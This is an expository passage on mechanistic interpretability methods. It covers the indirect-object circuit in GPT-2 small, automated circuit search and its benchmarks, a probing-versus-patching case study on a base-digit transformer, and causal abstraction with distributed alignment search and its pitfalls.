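In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching to find the GPT-2 small circuit discussed in the previous section, which completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The correct completion is the indirect object, Mary, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple algorithm can solve it by listing the names so far, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

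For the source inputs, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which kept the grammar intact but removed the repetition. They then worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected it directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They sorted 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | What its heads do | Path or test that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
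| Name movers | attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output | head to output: patching lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers | do the same but lower the name's logit | head to output: patching raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads | attend from the last token to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first | head to the name movers' queries |
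| Duplicate token heads | attend from the second "John" to the first | head to the S-inhibition heads' values |
| Induction heads | attend from the second "John" to the token after the first | head to the S-inhibition heads' values |
| Previous token heads | copy information about the first "John" to the next token | head to the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | copy the name when the name movers are missing | head to output, after ablating the name movers |

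Wang and colleagues used path patching to find candidate heads and other experiments to work out what those heads do. To test whether name movers copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name's token, passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that token, and converted the result into next-token scores. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

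They also used patching to find out whether the duplicate token and induction heads send forward the repeated name or the place where it first appeared. With "John and Mary … John" as the base and "Mary and John … John" as the source, both inputs have the answer "Mary" and the repeated name "John", but "John" first appears in a different place. If a patched head carries the name, nothing should change. If it carries the place, the name movers should avoid the second name in the base sentence, which is "Mary", and the model should lean towards "John", the wrong answer for both inputs.

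The evidence suggested that these heads mainly carry the repeated name's position rather than the name itself. Patching them with altered position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

Wang and colleagues then ran three tests on the circuit C. F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference when the heads outside it are mean-ablated, and M is the full model.

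- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, which gives the 87% mentioned earlier.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should stay close after losing the same heads K, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class. A search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.
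- **Minimality:** for every head there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that head as well makes a clear difference. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The completeness test detects when a circuit omits backup heads, because removing the same heads from the circuit and the model then breaks only the circuit. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the full circuit's, yet removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The large gaps for the full circuit mean that it fails the strictest version of the completeness test.

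Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model predict the wrong name. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something to Mary. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of such inputs without knowing the circuit.

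Later work has mostly confirmed which heads matter. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which splits activations into contributions instead of patching them, found all three name movers, both negative name movers and three of the backups in its first pass. The circuit's faithfulness scores have been less stable, since they change with the ablation rule. The ranking of its heads also depends on how researchers handle self-repair. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that under ordinary noising the backup name movers appear more important (an effect of 0.74) than the name movers (0.14). When they held selected later heads at their original values so they couldn't compensate, the order reversed, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

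### Automated circuit search

Wang and colleagues chose each step by hand. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the network's full graph of connections and removes them one at a time by patching in each one's value from the other input. It restores a connection only if removing it changes the output distribution by more than a set threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that the search never revisits a decision, that it can miss parts that work against the answer, and that its result depends on the threshold and the order of testing. If two connections are redundant, for example, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and keep the other.

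Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every connection with the gradient estimate and keeps the highest-scoring ones. On one code-completion task, its scores explained only about 27% of the variance in exact patching scores. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, because a circuit depends more on the order of the scores than on their size. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients for the estimate. Other methods give each part an adjustable mask between "keep" and "patch" and train the masks to preserve the behaviour while keeping few parts.

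*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares these methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and on tasks including IOI, arithmetic and school science questions. It measures each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and plots faithfulness against size. CPR is the area under this curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. With a random ranking, faithfulness typically stays at 0 until the circuit includes half the network and then climbs to 1, giving a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

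The table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last row is an entry to a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). This method discards connections whose effect changes sign when the data are resampled, then chooses among the rest by solving an optimisation problem.

| CMD (lower is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
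|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Stable signs plus optimisation | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |

By this measure, the simple tasks are almost solved, but the science questions are not. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, even though it measures the effects that EAP estimates. It was run on fewer examples because it is slow. It also patches one connection at a time, which may poorly predict the effect of changing many at once.

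CPR has become harder to interpret. In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their mask-learning method, MAttr, ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The curve is only 1 unit wide, so a CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits do the task well but don't reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits.

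In October 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits with those of their own method, which learns from patching sets of heads together. This can reveal the joint effect of primary heads and their backups. Calculated from their figures for twelve combinations of model and task, the average CMD was 0.24 for their method and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr's average is worse than that of random rankings of connections in the original benchmark. However, MAttr found faithful small circuits sooner, so neither method is better in every respect.

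In a separate test on attention heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much damage removing a circuit did and how specific the damage was to the task. With one setting per model, their method scored only slightly higher than exact patching of single heads, at 0.65 against 0.64 for damage and 0.48 against 0.47 for specificity. It had a clearer advantage in speed on a large model, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97 for exact patching.

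Small differences on such benchmarks may mean little. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much two faithfulness scores for the same circuit can differ when only the test examples are resampled, and the median was 5.6 percentage points. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a part's importance differs from input to input even under exact patching, so a search on another sample can also select a different circuit. The method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026) selects more consistent circuits than EAP-IG does, but they are not always more faithful.

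Results also vary with the choice of source inputs. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids that choice by running the model on paraphrases of the same prompt and looking for directions that the gradients have in common. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method did about as well as the EAP methods or better, and the ten heads it ranked highest for IOI all belonged to the known circuit. But without a contrasting input, it can't isolate one variable as the John and Mary sentences do.

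### Information carried and computation performed

Knowing which parts of a network matter and what information they carry is not enough to determine the algorithm it uses. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that researchers have increasingly automated the search for circuits, but explaining what the parts do still largely requires human analysis. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John", but could not explain why those heads attend where they do. They also did not explain what the MLP layers do, although the model could no longer do the task when they ablated every MLP after the first layer.

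In the earlier example, patching an activation from 31 + 46 into 23 + 45 changed the answer to 77, which meant that the activation held the sum. The result doesn't show how the network computed that sum. A network that adds digit by digit with carrying, one that adds by turning clock dials and one that combines heuristics would all answer 77, because each holds the sum somewhere before the output. To distinguish them, the researcher has to patch an intermediate quantity that only one of the three computes, such as the carry.

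## A worked case: one network examined by all three methods

Darade and Thorat used probes, ablation and patching in turn on their base-digit network. The later experiments show that the position where D enters the network passes on something much simpler than the calculation researchers would probably have described there if they had used only probes.

### The task and its candidate intermediates

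The network receives a number N from 0 to 999, a number base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. It must output

floor(N / Bᴰ) mod B

as two decimal digits, where floor means rounding down and mod B means the remainder after division by B. The formula suggests a staged algorithm whose candidate intermediates are Bᴰ, N / Bᴰ and the rounded quotient. The table extends the earlier example of N = 255 and B = 16 to three digit positions. In base 16, this number has two digits, both worth 15, since 15 × 16 + 15 = 255.

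| D | Bᴰ | N / Bᴰ | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 00 |

The last row is a query for a position beyond the number's highest digit, where the answer is always 00. The data include one such query for nearly every pair of N and B.

Every digit in the prompt is a separate token, and a tag marks the start of each of the three fields N, B and D. An output marker follows the fields. The network produces the first answer digit at the marker and the second at the position of the first. Darade and Thorat trained three copies of a ten-layer transformer from different random starting weights. They showed each training example with the fields in all six possible orders, but used the order N, B, D in their tests.

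The test questions paired values of N and B that had not appeared together in training. For example, training might include 255 with B = 10 and 254 with B = 16, but never 255 with B = 16. On these questions the three copies averaged 99.83% correct, and two of them made no mistakes. This rules out simple memorisation of the test questions and shows that the networks had learned something that works for new combinations within this range, but many different algorithms would give the same score.

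### Reading the intermediates

Darade and Thorat then fitted linear probes for each quantity in the formula, at every layer and position. The table gives the best score for each quantity and the score of a regression on the raw values of N, B and D. The last column compares the trained network with the same network before training:

gap closed = (R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained)

If the untrained network scored 0.90 and the trained one 0.933, training would have closed about a third of the gap.

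| Quantity | Best R² | Where | R² from raw inputs | Largest gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 1.00 | D's digit, layer 0 | 0.25 | 98.0% |
| N / Bᴰ, before or after rounding down | 0.96 | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.50 | 32.8% |
| Answer | 0.94 | second output position, layer 9 | 0.33 | 89.1% |

These results make the staged algorithm look very plausible, because the power is clearest first, then the quotient, then the answer. The digit of D is also a natural place to compute the quotient, since it comes after N and B and can attend to both. The raw-input regression shows that the quantities are much easier to read from the network's internal variables than from the prompt.

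The probe results call for caution because probes sometimes recovered the intermediates from untrained networks nearly as well as from trained ones. For the quotient, training never closed more than about a third of the gap, so much of the probes' success came from the architecture and the data.

An R² of 0.96 also allows large errors. In base 16, if N is spread evenly from 0 to 999 and D is equally often 0, 1, 2 and 3, the quotient has a standard deviation of about 257, mostly because it can reach 999 at D = 0 but only 62 at D = 1. The typical error at an R² of 0.96 is then about 51. To answer correctly for N = 255 at D = 1, the network has to distinguish 15.94, which gives 15, from 16, which gives 0.

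The raw-input control is also lenient, because it treats N, B and D as three numbers while the network receives separate digits. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) proposes a stricter baseline that gives the regression a separate yes-or-no input for every possible value of every digit. This baseline can fit any sum of separate functions of the digits, so if a probe beats it, that is evidence that the network has combined them. Merin also detected inputs in unexpected places. In four language models, the last token of the prompt carried information about a digit from the question, and in one of them it also carried information about a colour word from an irrelevant sentence.

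Darade and Thorat also fitted their probes by least squares without a ridge penalty, the kind of probe that misled Emneby and colleagues about birth years. None of this shows that the staged algorithm is wrong.

### Blocking the route from D

If the output positions get the quotient from the digit of D, they must get it through attention. The quotient is clearest at that digit after layer 2, so the attention heads in layer 3 would be the first to read it at its clearest. Darade and Thorat blocked this attention by setting the relevant scores to −10⁹ before the heads converted them into proportions, so the proportion for D's digit became zero. They blocked the layers cumulatively, first from the bottom of the network and then from the top, and left all other attention alone.

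| Blocked from the bottom | Accuracy | Blocked from the top | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 0 | 99.83% | layers 4–9 | 99.75% |
| layers 0–1 | 73.08% | layers 2–9 | 91.04% |
| layers 0–2 | 55.85% | layers 1–9 | 35.06% |
| all layers | 32.06% | all layers | 32.06% |

Always outputting 00 could account for much of the 32% accuracy that remains with every layer blocked. This answer requires no information about D, and it is correct for queries beyond the highest digit, which make up between a fifth and a third of the queries for most bases.

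Layer 1 made the largest difference. The networks got 91% right with only layers 0 and 1 open, but 35% with only layer 0 open. Reads from layer 4 onwards barely mattered while the earlier ones were available. With layers 0 and 1 blocked, however, accuracy was still 73%, so later reads could partly make up for the missing early ones.

This result casts doubt on the idea that the quotient is finished before the output positions read it. But the quotient was already highly readable at D's digit before layer 2, so an early read could still carry it. The blocking experiment can't settle this because it only shows when the outputs read from D's digit, not what information they get.

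### Patching the route from D

To find out what the route carries, Darade and Thorat took the keys and values that the output positions read from D's digit and replaced them with those from another prompt. They left the residual stream at D's digit unchanged, so the patch affected only what the output positions read.

They began with layer 1 alone, using sources with the same N and B as the base input but a different D. (The base input is unrelated to the number base B.) They used only pairs with different answers, which rules out pairing D = 0 with D = 1 for the number 255 in base 16. The network gave the source's answer in 67.63% of cases and kept its original answer in 25.11%. It switched to the source's answer in about 80% of cases in two copies but only 43% in the third. These results suggest that layer 1 carries much of the effect but not all of it.

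They then patched the route at every layer, using three sources for each base input: one that differed only in N, one only in B and one only in D. The base input N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, with the answer 15, shows why all three are needed. For each candidate, the table shows what the network should output if the route carries that candidate and the outputs get everything else from the base input.

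| Source | Carries D | Carries Bᴰ | Carries N / Bᴰ | Carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 600, B = 16, D = 1 | 15 | 15 | 05 | 05 |
| N = 255, B = 10, D = 1 | 15 | 09 | 09 | 05 |
| N = 255, B = 16, D = 2 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |

The 09 comes from mixing the two prompts. The source prompt gives 255/10 = 25.5, which rounds down to 25, but the outputs still have B = 16 from the base prompt, and 25 mod 16 is 9.

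When the source differed only in N or only in B, all three copies kept their original answer every time. When it differed only in D, they gave the source's answer in 99.84% of cases and never the original one. Only the "carries D" column matches these results. Changing D alone would not have distinguished the four candidates, since they all predict the same output in the last row.

The outputs therefore use D, or something that depends only on D, from a position where a probe can also decode Bᴰ almost perfectly. But the patch left the routes from N and B intact, so this experiment would not have detected a quotient at D's digit that served only as a backup for information arriving by those routes.

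Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations that help at the output positions also run at D's digit and may leave related quantities there that the outputs don't use. The order of the fields in training suggests another reason the outputs don't use them. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so D's digit has access to both N and B only when D comes last, in two of the six orders. An algorithm that always computed the quotient at D's digit would fail in the other four. A network trained only on the order N, B, D might therefore use a different algorithm, but the experiments don't test this.

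### Searching for the rest of the circuit

The quotient could still form elsewhere in the prompt, such as at the last digit of B, and then reach the outputs. Darade and Thorat therefore searched the attention routes between all positions, working backwards from the outputs. They blocked each route in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept a route if the first clear drop in accuracy was more than two percentage points, and included further layers while blocking them did substantial extra damage. They then searched for routes into the positions where the kept routes started.

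The resulting circuits contained 20.25% of the candidate connections, counting each layer separately. With the other connections blocked, the circuits got 93.40% of held-out queries right. Of the 18 pairs of positions connected in at least one of the three copies' circuits, 17 were connected in all three.

In the shared circuit, information from N, B and D stays separate until it reaches the outputs. Both output positions receive information from the digits of N, the last digit of B and the digit of D. The tens digit of B feeds its last digit, and the first output position feeds the second. In these pruned networks, the information the outputs receive from D's digit can't depend on N or B, yet accuracy remains above 90%. Pruning therefore supports the patching result.

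Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds on each copy. Only one route between fields appeared, from N's tag to B's tag, in 3 of the 27 searches. It can't carry the value of N, because the tag comes before N's digits. But the pruned networks lost about six points of accuracy, so minor routes may combine the fields earlier. The search also covered only attention and left the MLP layers intact, so it shows which positions exchange information but not what happens to it at each position.

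### Similar results in other networks

The three copies share one architecture and one training set. Darade and Thorat also trained a five-layer version and got similar results. Patching the whole route changed the answer in 99.87% of cases when D differed and in none when only N or B differed. So the finding doesn't depend on having ten layers, but the five-layer network is still a small transformer trained on the same task with the same six field orders.

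Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap between probe and intervention results on a different task. Their two-layer networks predicted closing brackets in strings such as "([{}])", which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the probe's directions had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the correct opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further interventions on queries and keys suggested that the readable directions help direct that attention. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the ablation alone that the network didn't use them, and the same could be true of the quotient in the base-digit network.

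Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that a much larger model, Llama-3-8B, can also do arithmetic late and at a single token. They prevented the tokens from exchanging information about a particular sum for the first 15 layers, let only the last token read from the others for the next two, and blocked nearly all exchange after that. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right, so it didn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token. When multiplying two numbers under the same restrictions, it solved only 71% of the problems that the full model got right.

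On other tasks, a network does use an intermediate value before the output. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without naming the country. Replacing the residual stream at the city's last token with that of a city in another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts, so the model was using the country at that position. A probe could read the country equally well at the last token of the prompt, with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the residual stream at that token had no effect through layer 20.

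### The step left unexplained

Darade and Thorat traced N, B and D to the output positions but did not work out how the network combines them there, and they don't claim that it never computes the formula. The MLP layers at the output positions could calculate the power, the quotient and the remainder in turn, or they could combine many rules that each cover some of the cases. The late rise in the answer's readability fits both possibilities.

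Patching single intermediates at the output positions could help decide between them. If the base input is N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, and the source is N = 600, B = 10 and D = 1, each candidate would lead to a different answer. The answer should become 09 if the patched activation held Bᴰ, 12 if it held the rounded quotient (60), and 00 if it held the finished answer.

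## Testing a whole candidate algorithm by swapping variables

The experiment suggested for the base-digit network would swap one intermediate quantity and compare the network's answer with each candidate algorithm's prediction. Researchers can test a whole algorithm by doing the same for each of its variables, over many pairs of inputs. The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network always lead to the same output.

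### The definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formal version of this condition. In simplified notation, it is

τ(N(x, i)) = A(τ(x), ω(i))

where N is the network, A the algorithm, x an input and i an intervention that overwrites some of the network's activations. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then run the algorithm. The two sides must agree for every input and every intervention that ω can translate, on the intermediate variables as well as the output.

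Both functions come from the alignment map. The map assigns each variable its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and a further group holds the activations that match no variable in the algorithm. For intermediate variables, the researcher gets the translation rule by running every input through both the network and the algorithm. The rule translates a group's activations on each input into the variable's value on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations in the group but different values of the variable, the candidate fails under that map.

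This rule translates only activations that some input produces, so researchers test the map with activations taken from other inputs. They call these tests interchange interventions. Each one is an activation patch whose output the algorithm has already predicted.

### Swapping a variable by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is "yes" if

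(a = b) = (c = d)

which means that either both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, P for "a = b" and Q for "c = d", and answers "yes" when P and Q have the same value.

They also built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm. In a simplified version, the objects are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and there are four hidden units to begin with:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c)

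The sum u = h₁ + h₂ is the distance between a and b, and v = h₃ + h₄ is the distance between c and d. The network then computes

s = |u − v| − 0.9(u + v)

and answers "no" if s is above zero and "yes" otherwise. If exactly one pair matches, s is a tenth of the other pair's distance, so the answer is "no". If both match, s is zero, and if neither does, s is negative. The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to P, which is true when both units are zero, and h₃ and h₄ to Q in the same way.

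With (1, 1, 2, 3) as the base and (1, 2, 3, 3) as the source, the answer to both is "no" because each has one matching pair. If we copy P from the source into the base, P becomes false while Q stays false, and the algorithm outputs "yes". In the network, the same swap changes (h₁, h₂) from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Both distances are then 1, s is −1.8, and the network also outputs "yes". The test is demanding because units that held nothing relevant, or only the final answer, would have left the output at "no".

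Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's predicted output ÷ all swaps

The table shows five swaps of P. The last column uses a faulty alignment map, which assigns only h₁ to P.

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Swapping h₁ and h₂ | Swapping only h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | yes | yes | no |
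| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 1, 2 | no | no | no |
| **IIA** | | | **1.0** | **0.6** |

The faulty map fails because h₁ is zero both when a equals b and when a is smaller than b. It still predicts three out of five swaps correctly, and guessing would get about half right, so a moderate IIA is weak evidence that a map is correct.

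With three objects there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable and 531,441 combinations for swapping both variables from two different sources. Geiger and colleagues verified by computer that their hand-built network satisfies the definition on all of them. For larger networks, researchers can only test a sample, and they usually compare only the outputs. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't identify a single algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues found several that achieved it in one small network.

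### Distributed alignment search

Training a network on the same task gives no guarantee that P will have units of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for directions instead. Their example is a network that computes "a AND b" with two hidden units:

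h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b, h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network's hidden values, h₁ and h₂, are its two inputs rotated by 20°, so each hidden unit mixes both inputs. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we want to copy the value of a. The algorithm then outputs "true", because both inputs are 1. The base's activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's are (0.60, 1.28). Swapping h₁ alone gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network wrongly outputs "false". If we first undo the rotation, the activations become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating again gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

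In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it by gradient descent:

1. Choose a variable of the candidate algorithm, a place in the network, and a number of dimensions k.
2. Start with k random directions at right angles to one another, as the columns of a matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input and record their activations, h_b and h_s.
4. Run the base again with its activation replaced by h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b). This gives it the source's values along the k directions and leaves everything else alone.
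5. Compute the loss −ln p(y\*), where y\* is the output that the algorithm predicts after the same swap and p(y\*) is the probability the network gives it.
6. Adjust R to lower the loss, and repeat from step 3 with other inputs.

The loss is 1.61 if the network gives the predicted output a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The search changes only R and keeps the network's weights and the algorithm fixed.

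As with probes, researchers need to measure IIA on fresh inputs. If they tried several places or values of k, they need to choose among them on separate data too. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant called Boundless DAS, which avoids trying values of k one by one by learning a mask that sets how much of each rotated coordinate to take from the source.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to three-layer networks trained on hierarchical equality. They compared the algorithm above with one that computes only "a = b" as an intermediate step and one that only stores a. All three algorithms solve the task perfectly. The table gives the IIA in a network with 16 units per layer, using subspaces of the same size.

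| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a = b" and "c = d" | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| "a = b" only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of a | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The algorithm with both equalities fits the first layer perfectly. For the same algorithm and layer, an exhaustive search over groups of neighbouring neurons found no score above 0.60, so the variables lie along directions that cut across neurons. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the pairs used to train R and each is the best of three runs.

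The MIB benchmark, described above for circuits, also has a track for locating the variables of a given algorithm. In its original comparison, DAS did best on this track, while SAE features did no better than plain neurons. However, DAS has an advantage because, unlike an SAE, it trains on the algorithm's predictions.

### A variable or its ingredients

The IIA for "a = b" can be perfect even before the network has computed that variable. If a part of the network stores a and b separately and later layers compare them, copying that part copies both values, and therefore also whether they are equal. Every swap then has the predicted result.

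Geiger and colleagues found such a case in BERT, which they tested on sentence pairs that differ in one word. The task was to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, as "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". In layer 9, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word implies the other. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside that subspace to find the individual words, and swapping these gave an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the two words separately, and BERT had not yet compared them.

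The same check on the equality networks gave about 0.51, which is chance. The subspace for "a = b" didn't contain a separable copy of a, so the network had computed the equality by that layer. The check needs no new kind of experiment. Without it, a high IIA shows only that the subspace contains the information needed to compute the variable.

### Swaps that open a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised a different objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showing that a swap can produce the expected change in output through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

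Suppose a network reports a feature x, which is either 1 or −1. The residual stream carries x directly to the output. An MLP layer along the way has a unit m that equals x, but nothing reads it. The layer also has a unit n that is zero on every input, though the output would respond strongly if it weren't:

output = x + 2n

In normal use, the MLP layer contributes nothing. If the base has x = −1 and the source has x = 1, then (m, n) is (−1, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source. DAS could learn the direction (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two units. The base's component along it is −0.71 and the source's is 0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the base's activations. They become (0, 1), and the output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, as predicted. The swap works equally well when the base and source trade places, so the IIA is perfect.

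The chosen direction correlates with x because of m and affects the output because of n. Patching the whole layer would have revealed this, because (1, 0) leaves the output at −1.

Makelov and colleagues argue that MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. In the indirect-object task, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier circuit analysis had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction for the same information that passed further tests, and they consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

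In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, so researchers who search for illusions may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

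The reply's criticism of the definition is reasonable. In a wide layer, almost any direction has a component that doesn't affect later layers, so having such a component isn't enough to show that a direction is illusory. But the example above doesn't depend on the definition. DAS optimises for the predicted output, and its loss doesn't favour paths that the network normally uses.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) make this measurable by asking whether a swap produces activations that the network would never produce by itself. The swap in the example does, because n is zero on every input and the swap sets it to 1. They prove that, for most shapes of data, swapping single coordinates will eventually produce such activations. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the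 first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods, including Boundless DAS. They regard a shift as harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and as a problem if it activates a hidden path. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, they added a penalty that kept the swapped activations closer to natural ones without changing the swaps' accuracy. This suggests that the swaps in that model didn't depend on the part of the shift that the penalty removed. They present the penalty as a first step, and it doesn't prove that a given swap uses the normal path. Patching the whole component is a quicker check, though backup components elsewhere in the network can hide a real effect.

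### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The rotation in DAS is a linear map, but causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
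- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

The conclusion holds because a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, using the network's activations only to tell inputs apart. If every input has its own activations, the map can identify the input from them, look up the values that the algorithm's variables would have, and put those values in separate coordinates. After a swap, the map must turn the new combination of coordinates back into activations. These can be any activations that lead to the predicted output, and the third assumption ensures that some exist.

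The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The theorem doesn't cover whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so they tested this separately.

On the hierarchical equality task, they compared rotations with non-linear maps built from small invertible networks. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments, but this time on held-out pairs. With non-linear maps, IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the variables are. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even in a network with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

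They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

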